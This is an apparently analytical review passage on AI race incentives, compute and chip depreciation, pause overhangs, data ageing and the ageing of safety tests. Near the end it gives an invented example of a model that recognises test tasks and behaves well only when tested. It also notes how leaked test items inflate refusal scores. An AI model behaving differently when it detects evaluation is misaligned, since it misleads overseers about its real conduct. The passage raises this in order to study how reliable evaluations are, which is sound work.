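In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how strong the incentive to race could be. The model extends the 18-month scenario from Gan's work on a single developer to three developers, each of which chooses a share of compute for capability research and keeps it throughout. The developers can't respond to each other during the race, so the model measures the incentive to go faster but leaves out promises and threats.

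A developer that arrives a month later gives up some income and some chance of winning the market. In return, the total danger falls, because safety research has had more time. In equilibrium, the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month equals

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A rule that sets the same pace for everyone would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, because the industry as a whole gains nothing from deciding which member wins.

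| | Share of compute for capability research | Months to the final level | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common share that is best for all three together | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Best common share if it may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real competition. Gan set κ so that racing developers would choose 50 percent, and the payoffs leave out income from customers before the finish. A real company that cut capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute would probably lose much of its business long before month 69.

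The prize also accounts for less of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when the technology is less dangerous. Removing the link between speed and the prize closes 91 percent of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but 69 percent when that chance is 25 percent. These shares depend on removing the link before making each developer count the full danger it creates. In the opposite order, they fall to 39 percent and 20 percent.

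A single developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by a rule that binds all three. By contrast, in the middle case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one firm's restraint can hold because its rival's behaviour depends on it. The developers in Gan's model can't make their restraint conditional on each other's, so the model may understate what they could achieve by watching each other.

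Sharing the technology itself would go further than making progress visible. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But companies release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which US President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan concludes that the accord leaves the incentive to race in place because it is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

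The audits could still lead companies to spend more on safety. In the model, if every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racing developers increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because their payoffs don't include income from customers and so they leave no compute for customers in this case.

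### Less time to learn

Racing can make safety lag behind capability even if no developer cuts its safety budget. In Gan's model, a developer that uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research learns the same amount from it each month, however fast its capability rises. If the developer halves its capability research and keeps the safety share at 5 percent, it reaches the final capability level about four months later, and the extra learning lowers the hazard at that level by about 30 percent.

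As in the single-developer case, this benefit outweighs the harm from spending longer with dangerous models. But the benefit depends on learning that takes time. If a developer could buy the same knowledge immediately, or could learn it only by studying the final model, a slower approach would help much less.

The share of compute a developer spends on safety can therefore be misleading. Two developers may both spend 5 percent, but the one that races has less safety knowledge at every level of capability.

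### Releasing too early or too late

The models above concern the speed of development. Choi and colleagues instead consider two firms that already have an AI system and must decide when to release it. Each can release now or spend one period testing. Release reveals whether the system is safe, while testing may miss a problem. The first firm to release keeps more than half the market if its system is safe and the other firm enters later.

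Suppose both systems have a 20 percent chance of being unsafe together and are otherwise both safe. A safe system earns 100 a period for whoever controls the market, and a failure costs 450. Tests always find the problem, the first firm to release keeps 70 percent of the market, and firms do not discount future payoffs. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these expected payoffs, with firm A's first.

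| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 40, 40 | 24, 46 |
| A releases now | 46, 24 | 35, 35 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested first. If the first firm to release keeps only 60 percent of the market, each firm prefers to test if the other does too, but releases early if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 55 percent, both firms test.

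Competition can also delay release for too long. If the two systems are very similar and tests often miss problems, a firm can learn more from its rival's release than from its own tests. Each firm then wants the other to go first, and sometimes neither releases, even though their combined earnings would be higher if they did. But similarity can also speed up release, because it makes it more likely that both systems will be safe and that the firms will have to share the market, which raises the value of being first.

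The example directly supports the idea that competition can make firms skip testing they could have done, because both firms have a perfect test available and release without using it. It supports this only for the last step before release. The model also assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after one period, but for some disasters that would be much too late.

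### Short and long races

The length of a race can affect how much risk developers take. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a fixed number of steps. Every step brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe developer moves one step a round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe one moves s steps a round, where s is greater than 1, but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

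In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income along the way. If everyone takes risks, developers finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of a setback. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

But developers will not necessarily choose safety at that point. Against another safe developer, a safe one gets half the prize on average, and against an unsafe one it gets nothing. An unsafe developer gets half against its own kind and all of it against a safe one. Before counting its speed and risk, it therefore gets three times as much over the two encounters. Safe behaviour spreads only if

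p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour still takes over. Below 33 percent, taking the risk is better even for the group in the model, although its main version counts only the developers' payoffs and assumes that a setback harms only the developer who took the risk.

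In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. When the chance of a setback is 60 percent, safe developers and those that start safe and then copy their rival replace the unsafe ones. Under some conditions, a long race can make developers too careful, and taking more risk would raise their average payoff.

Han and colleagues assume that developers copy the strategies of those that earn more, rather than planning ahead. This may be reasonable for habits that spread among many companies over years, but a handful of frontier developers have few chances to learn from completed races.

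### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with people. Participants raced in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

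Participants who won or tied also had a risk of a setback proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, so someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. In the short-race model, unsafe behaviour takes over at 60 percent and safe behaviour at 90 percent, but the boundary between the two ranges applies only roughly here because the experiment also paid people for each round.

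The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players responded to their rival. If the other player had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis (p = 0.002). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

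The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when people's first choices were left out (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that the effect disappears or reverses. The researchers also hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment should test the results before anyone relies on them.

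Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that reproduces the broad pattern, using players who always choose the same option and players who copy their rival's last choice. The model fit best with a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency for successful strategies to spread, so it offers a possible explanation of the results but not strong evidence for that explanation.

The finding that people respond to a rival's last move is consistent with theories in which restraint depends on what rivals do. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition rather than the higher pay for Unsafe choices. The risk was also private, whereas the danger in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh threatens all the firms at once. Participants chose only between two speeds.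 They had no safety budget to spend early or late, and nothing they learned about safety in one round could protect them in the next.

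## How ageing compute changes the timing

When a developer slows down, the chips it has already bought keep ageing, and some people see this as a reason to hurry. Whether they are right depends on what the chips are losing, because people use *depreciation* for at least four different losses.

### Four kinds of loss

Physical failure causes the smallest loss. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects records for the A100 and H100, Nvidia's leading AI chips of 2020 and 2022. In one research cluster, operators replaced about 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s a year, though these rates are based on only six replaced chips. A much higher figure for the H100, 9 percent a year, also circulates, but it comes from counting interruptions while Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Those interruptions include memory errors, most of which need only a restart, not a new chip.

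BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous Google architect's claim that heavily used chips last one to three years. But it also cites Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips still run at full capacity. Operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use their chips heavily for five to six years and then give them lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

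*Accounting life* is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts. Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, up from three in 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Amazon also moved to six but returned to five for some equipment in 2025. Meta moved to 5.5 years in January 2025, which reduced its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion, according to the company filing cited in Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

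*Market value* usually falls as better chips arrive. Zeoli reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $2.75 in September 2026. The A100 rented for $4.10 in 2020 and now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18 percent a year. Second-hand prices have fallen faster. By March 2026 an A100 had lost 84 percent of its launch price and the older V100 had lost 99.4 percent, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026).

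Prices can also rise when compute is scarce. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier.

A chip loses *competitive value* when rivals install more chips. It still does the same number of calculations, but they are a smaller share of the total.

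| What the owner loses | Example | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | Replacements in the research cluster | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| Book value | Equal write-offs over six years or three | 17% or 33% of the original cost |
| Market value | A100 rents and second-hand prices | 18% and 27% |
| Share of all AI compute | Buying nothing while the total doubles every seven months | 70% |

The earlier two-stock example used depreciation rates of 10 and 50 percent per half-year. A100 rents have fallen by about 9 percent per half-year and second-hand prices by about 15 percent, so market value falls at close to the lower rate. A developer that stops buying chips loses about 45 percent of its share of total compute per half-year, which is close to the higher rate.

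### Three years or six

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming their chips last too long. He thinks two to three years is realistic, and he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that matches how long they keep them in service.

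Jarc, a critic quoted by Fortune (2025), put a chip's economic life at one to two years because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro called fears about depreciation overstated. The dispute continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

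The two sides are partly talking about different losses. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that an old chip may still work even if its owner's accounts are wrong or it was a poor investment. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earns about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If rents then stay at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

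The chip earns half of its six-year income in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year. The evidence supports a useful life nearer to six years than three, but Burry's side has a better case about timing, since the usual accounts don't reflect that a chip earns much of its money early.

How long chips last matters more for reported profits than for the current pace of AI. If total AI compute has doubled every seven months, as World Commerce Review reports, chips more than three years old provide only about 3 percent of it. Scrapping them all would set the industry back by about nine days. Chip lifespan would matter much more if purchases stopped growing, because a six-year life would then support twice as many working chips as a three-year life.

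### What an idle day costs

Suppose a developer owns chips that cost $50 billion and writes them off evenly. The chips lose about $27 million of book value a day over five years, or $46 million a day over three. A two-week pause would then seem to cost $380 million or $640 million.

That calculation is wrong, because the developer writes off the same amount whether or not the chips run. The pause costs only the output that the developer loses. At Zeoli's price, $50 billion buys 1.25 million H100s. If the developer could rent them out at $2.35 an hour for 70 percent of the time, they would bring in about $49 million a day. Leaving them idle loses that income, minus a small saving on electricity. (In practice, so many chips coming onto the market at once would lower the rent.)

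The true cost can therefore be higher than the write-off. A six-year-old A100, for example, may have no book value left, so its daily write-off would be zero, but Zeoli estimates that it still earns about three times what it costs to run.

The developer can use its chips for other work while training is paused. Suppose training is worth $60 million a day to the developer, and customers would pay $49 million a day for the same compute. Pausing training to serve customers with all the chips then costs the developer $11 million a day. Using the chips for safety research instead costs the full $60 million a day, but the developer gets the research in return.

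### How far developers can move training chips

Gan's paper on allocating compute quotes Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock market listing, which contains evidence on both sides. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. This suggests that customers would quickly take up some of the chips freed by a pause. But Anthropic also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Gan suggests that compute built for training might be an example.

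Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so giving them the rest would multiply the compute serving them by at least 3.7. A company that can't meet current demand could easily sell some extra capacity, but it might not find buyers for nearly four times as much at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that many large businesses still use AI mainly for basic tasks that older models can handle.

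Owners can also extend the useful lives of ageing chips by moving them to less demanding tasks (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). xAI, which makes its own models, has even agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic, a competitor.

Hardware that is hard to move increases the losses from a temporary pause, because more of it sits idle, but it can reduce the losses from a permanently slower pace. In Gan's single-developer model, if customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end, the best plan with constant shares leaves capability research at 50 percent. If customers can never use more than 45 percent of the compute, they lose less from waiting, and the best such plan cuts capability research to about 41 percent.

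### Using chips now, buying them later and keeping up

A developer that already owns chips has a reason to use them soon, though not necessarily to train a stronger model. In Zeoli's example, an H100 earns about a third of its six-year income in the first year. An owner that leaves the chip idle for that year can recover the lost income only if the chip lasts longer or rental prices rise.

The same ageing gives a developer that has not yet bought chips a reason to wait. Friedman, in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, quotes someone who had held back from buying to avoid getting "stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Suppose a chip costs $40,000, the price of the same computing power falls by 30 percent in a year, and interest is 5 percent. Waiting a year saves $14,000 in price and interest, so the developer should buy now if the chip would earn $32,500 in that year,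 but wait if it would earn only $12,000.

Falling prices also change the two-stock example. Suppose the prices of capability and safety both fall by 10 percent every half-year, both stocks lose 10 percent, and the developer can move money between periods. Money spent on capability in period one then buys 2.5 times as much value as in period five, down from 3.75 times. Safety for period five costs 2.9 times as much if the developer buys it in period one rather than period five, up from 1.87 times. If each period has a fixed budget, the comparison between early and late safety doesn't change, because buying a unit of safety still means giving up one unit of capability.

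A developer therefore has a reason to wait for cheaper compute before running experiments that need a lot of it, but little reason to postpone safety work that mainly needs people and time.

Competition can outweigh the savings from waiting. If total compute doubles every seven months, a developer with 100 units has to add about 100 more in that time to keep its share, but needs less than one unit to replace broken chips. The pressure to keep buying therefore comes almost entirely from rivals' growth rather than wear. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, according to Gan. That is slightly faster than doubling every seven months, though spending isn't the same as computing power.

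Falling prices can help a laggard catch up, because it can buy newer chips for less than the leader paid for the same computing power. But falling behind has its own cost. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the rate at which a firm's AI capital loses value is

δ₀ + δ₁ × growth of the technological frontier + δ₂ × gap behind the leading rival

where δ₀ represents ordinary wear and upkeep, and δ₁ and δ₂ determine how strongly the other two matter. Suppose wear and frontier growth together cost every firm 15 percent a year, and δ₂ is 0.5. A firm that is level with its rival loses 15 percent, but one with a gap of 0.2 (about 18 percent less capital) loses 25 percent. The last term fits models better than chips. Customers may abandon an inferior model, while the chips that run it can still serve someone else.

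A developer usually has more reason to use the chips it already owns now than to wait, especially during a shortage. Waiting to order more makes sense if prices are falling faster than the chips can earn and no rival is close. But when rivals are doubling their compute within months and a larger share of compute helps to win the market, a developer may buy now even if the same computing power will cost 30 percent less next year. In 2026, scarce compute and rapid growth favoured using existing chips now and buying more.

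### Leases and purchase commitments

Contracts affect how much money a company can save by pausing. A company that owns fully written-off chips pays mainly to run them, while one that rents keeps paying the full price. But unlike an owner, a renter that can cancel its contract can stop paying when it no longer needs the chips.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Most of the total is for compute, and most of it can't be cancelled. It includes five-year leases from Broadcom worth about $161.2 billion. Anthropic's contract with xAI is more flexible. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and can be cancelled with 90 days' notice, but only from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

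If Anthropic stopped for six months after that and gave notice on the first day, it could avoid about three months of payments to xAI ($9.3 billion), but it would still owe Google all of its minimum payments. Cancelling could let a rival rent the xAI chips, so a developer that planned to resume might prefer to keep paying.

Fixed commitments therefore make it more urgent to find a use for the compute, and they limit the gains from waiting for cheaper chips. A lease on particular chips limits those gains the most. A contract that only sets a minimum amount of spending may still let the customer choose newer chips later, depending on its terms.

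Delivery timing adds another risk. If the chips arrive late, Anthropic can't meet demand, and if they arrive before the demand does, it pays for idle computers. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects its profit margins may shrink when new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue it will support. A developer with idle chips would give up little revenue by lending them to safety research for a while, though it would also be under more pressure to find paying customers.

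### Whether a pause makes later progress faster

A developer can't save unused computing time for later, but it can keep its chips and add new ones during a pause. It may therefore have much more compute after the pause than before it, a build-up called a *compute overhang*. This can happen even if no chips sit idle, because the developer can use them to serve customers during the pause and move them back to research when it ends.

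Gan calculates the effect in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using the same 18-month scenario as before. With compute doubling every six months, a developer that pauses for the first 12 months resumes with four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so progress restarts at twice its original speed. The equations imply that the developer then needs about 11 months to reach the final level instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays completion by only about five months. The second half of the rise in capability also takes less time, 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

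In this scenario, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything about safety. The developer spends the pause with a weak model that poses little danger, then progresses faster afterwards and so spends less time with each dangerous model. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster progress removes 0.20. A pause that starts after about month 13 has the opposite effect, because the model is already dangerous by then.

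The case against pausing is that moving faster afterwards may be dangerous. Gan assumes that, for a given amount of progress in safety research, each step up in capability carries the same risk at any speed. If a rapid series of steps leaves people too little time to notice and fix problems, the catch-up could add more risk than it removes. The AI Futures Project fears that if an international agreement leaves chips idle, AI could advance very quickly once the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists the overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

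How developers use the pause matters more in Gan's scenario. If a developer moves its capability compute to safety research for the first 12 months and then returns to its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and the developer then puts half of its larger stock of compute back into capability research, the chance is 20 percent. Most of the reduction in risk remains despite the faster catch-up, at least if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

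Growing compute can also make a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that agree to stop advancing when one is six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress had come from copying the leader. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to detect the breach and respond.

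A shorter warning time requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries only until about month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost would make it worthwhile until month 32. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but any long pause in which both sides keep adding compute would have the same problem.

The size of the build-up also depends on how developers respond. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate during a pause, but a developer that expected a long pause might order fewer chips, though existing contracts would still bring in new capacity for years. A regulator could prevent the sudden catch-up by limiting how much compute developers put back into capability research when the pause ends, leaving the rest for customers and safety research.

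## How ageing data, models and safety tests change the timing

Chips can work for six years or more, but a developer also needs training data, and it earns its money from the resulting models. Data and models age at different speeds. The different products of safety work also age at different speeds, which affects how much of that work a developer can sensibly postpone.

### How data loses value

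The simplest reason data ages is that facts change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "stale recall" for an answer that was once right and is now wrong. In its example, an old Llama 2 model names Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club PSG, but the coach is Luis Enrique.

Some facts last much longer than others. In a sample from Wikipedia, *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found a median life of 46 days for the most changeable kind of content and 3,740 days (about ten years) for entries in information boxes, such as chemical formulas. Categories such as "British scientists" never went out of date. These figures probably exaggerate how fast facts become false, because editors also rewrite sentences that are still true.

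People's behaviour changes too. Revolut, a financial technology company, trained a model on 25 months of customer activity. According to *PRAGMA* (2026), it left out older records partly because they may reflect habits and product features that no longer matter.

Data can also lose its competitive value while remaining just as useful for training. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) studies ageing data using Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download for free. A developer that trains on this archive gains no advantage over a rival that does the same.

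More recently, text written by AI models has mixed with human writing. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI-text detector on two large collections of web pages. The estimated probability that a page was model-written was flat until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then rose sharply. Model-written text can't be the main cause of the long-term changes they found in web text, because those began years earlier. They didn't test whether it makes training worse. If it does, older human writing could become more valuable with age.

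### How fast data ages

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how text loses value as it ages, using Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They trained small language models on text from one period and tested how well the models predicted text from another. They worked out how much text from the test period would have given the same result. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

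If data lost value at a constant rate, it would lose about 9 percent a year, or 5 percent per half-year. That would be slower than the fall in rents for the A100 chip, which is about 18 percent a year. But Valavi and colleagues argue that the rate for data isn't constant, because larger datasets lose a larger share of their value.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a model's error has two parts. One comes from having too little data and equals 1/n, where n is the number of documents in millions. The other comes from changes in the world since people wrote the documents and equals 0.01, however many old documents there are. (The numbers are invented.)

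| Old documents (millions) | Total error | Current documents that would do as well (millions) | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 91 | 9% |

An unlimited supply of old documents would be worth no more than 100 million current ones. A newcomer with enough recent data can therefore match a company that has collected data for decades, and a large company depends more on new data than on its archive. Valavi and colleagues add that old data can make a model worse, though they think giving old data less weight is better than deleting it.

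The 9 percent figure is a poor guide to the rate for today's frontier models because it comes from a 45-million-parameter model and a single website. Frontier developers train on far more text, which by this argument should lose a larger share of its value, but their models may also be better at learning what still applies from old text.

The direction of the effect holds in newer work. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of web text and found that its predictions got steadily worse as the gap between training and test years grew. Models did worse at predicting later text than earlier text, which is a problem for developers because customers always use a model after its training. In another experiment, models trained only on the latest five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better than models trained on all years. For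 scientific preprints, recent data had no clear advantage.

### Data that keeps its value

Li and colleagues measured these differences between subjects more directly. They updated a model month by month with web text from 2013 to 2024 and compared it with one trained on the whole period. The table converts some of their results into percentages that show how much worse the updated model was at predicting text, first from the same time as its latest training data and then from later.

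| Subject | Text from the same time | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions | 5% worse | 15% worse |
| Documentation for PyTorch, software released in 2016 | No difference | 19% worse |
| Questions and answers about mathematics | 3% worse | 1% worse |
| Documentation for NumPy, software released in 1995 | 7% worse | 7% worse |

Knowledge of mathematics and NumPy hardly aged, while knowledge of newer software aged quickly. Mixing old web text into each update improved results for mathematics and NumPy but worsened them for Stack Overflow and PyTorch.

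A correct proof stays correct, and so does a computer-checkable answer to a programming exercise, as long as the programming language still works the same way. Developers can therefore buy such problems years before they use them. But a problem loses value once a model solves it every time, because the model then has little more to learn from it. How quickly that happens depends on how fast models improve.

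To spend its data budget well, a developer should buy data that stays useful early, and collect news, customer records and software documentation shortly before training. It doesn't need to retrain its model from scratch whenever the data ages. Li and colleagues found that regularly updating a model on new data, with some old data mixed in, nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less compute. Ageing data is therefore a weak reason to hurry, since a developer that pauses can update its model afterwards.

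### The commercial life of a model

Models lose their lead much faster than most data loses its value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how long each model held the top score on the group's capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks.

Some of these changes of leader meant little to customers, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher. A company can therefore hold the lead for longer than any one of its models.

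A model with a short life has less time to earn back its development cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the figures for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model for about four months in 2025. In that time, OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve its users. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Even ignoring salaries, marketing and administration, GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the same rate to earn that $5 billion back.

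These are estimates from public reports, and it isn't clear which costs belong to which model. The revenue includes everything else OpenAI sold, such as access to GPT-4o. Sevilla and colleagues point out that an unprofitable model may still be a good investment, because it attracts customers and investors, and the research behind it helps with later models.

A model loses value faster than the knowledge gained from building it. A developer that has finished a model has a strong reason to sell it quickly, but much of what its researchers learned will still be useful for the next one. Treating the whole development budget as worthless after seven weeks would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast capability depreciates.

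A developer under pressure to sell quickly may cut short useful training as well as testing. Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably kept OpenAI from spending more time and compute on training GPT-5.

### What a four-week test costs

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would lead for seven weeks, but spends the first four weeks testing it before release. If the rival's next release date is fixed, the developer loses 57 percent of its time in the lead. If it can do half of the testing before training ends, it loses two weeks, or 29 percent.

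Income falls by less than this, because customers don't all leave on the day a better model appears. Suppose the model earns 10 a week for the seven weeks it leads, then 6 a week for another 11 weeks until its developer replaces it. It earns 136 over those 18 weeks, which is about as long as GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. A four-week delay takes four weeks from the model's lead and costs 40, or 29 percent. If the developer's previous model earns 6 a week during the delay, the net loss is 16, or 12 percent.

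The cost almost disappears if every rival tests for four weeks too. All the releases move back by the same amount, and each model still leads for seven weeks. The developer gets its income four weeks later, which at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month lowers its value by about a quarter of a percent. (This assumes that work on the next models continues during testing and that customers don't give up on AI while they wait.)

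| | What the developer loses through a four-week test |
|---|---|
| Only time in the lead counts | 57% |
| The model also sells after losing the lead | 29% |
| The previous model also sells during the test | 12% |
| All rivals test for four weeks as well | About 0.25% |

Most of what a developer loses by testing therefore comes from rivals that don't test. Short leads increase the loss, since the same four weeks would have taken only 8 percent of GPT-4's longer time at the top. They give a developer good reason to prefer a testing rule that binds everyone, and to do as much testing as it can before the model is finished, but they don't show that it can't bear the loss.

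### How safety tests age

A test result applies to one version of a model, so a developer that trains a new version has to run the test again, even if the questions are still good. If the questions have also aged, the developer has to update them too.

The best measurements of how tests age come from tests of capability. Thomas and colleagues used tests with dated questions to measure how well a model's score on older questions predicted its score on newer ones. Across 19 models and 12 sets of questions, the predictions got worse as the questions got older. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the typical error more than doubled as the questions went from 1 month old to 12.

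An old test can overstate or understate how well a model handles newer material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on more recent questions about the news but worse on more recent scientific citations. A more capable model doesn't necessarily lose accuracy more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which newer models were better overall but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release.

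These rates may not apply to safety tests, which measure what harm a model could do or how it behaves, and so can go out of date for other reasons. One is saturation, when models score too highly for the test to show differences between them. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, because the model couldn't do the task. Once models pass easily, developers can no longer use the test to argue that they are harmless. They then need a harder test, or safeguards that work even if the model has the ability.

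Test questions can also leak into training data. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, keeps some of its test material secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, and plans to hold back more. Its index measures capability, but a leak can distort safety results too. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of harmful requests it hasn't seen before and all of those it saw in training. If 30 of a test's 100 requests have leaked, the model refuses 72 and looks safer than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a leak can instead make the model look more dangerous, because it may have memorised answers it couldn't have worked out.

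Safety tests can also become less accurate as models get better at recognising them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 percent of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. If the next model recognises 95 percent of test tasks, the measured rate falls to 0.25 percent, although the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use. In this invented example, the tests age because models become more capable, so a developer that releases models faster also makes its tests unreliable sooner.

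Developers can respond by writing new questions, keeping them secret and making test tasks more like real work. They have to repeat some of this for each generation of models, and writing all the questions years ahead would be wasteful.

### Safeguards and methods

Developers can reuse some safeguards more than others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes that model's weights, so a developer that trains a new model from scratch has to repeat the safety training. It can keep the instructions, the examples and the staff who know how to use them, so the second time should be cheaper.

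A separate filter that checks requests can work with several models, but the requests change over time. In a related experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained a model to identify the type of weakness behind reported software flaws. The model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the next year's reports when its labelled examples all came from the latest year than when the same number came from all earlier years. A filter for cyberattacks might also need fresh examples, though the experiment didn't test one.

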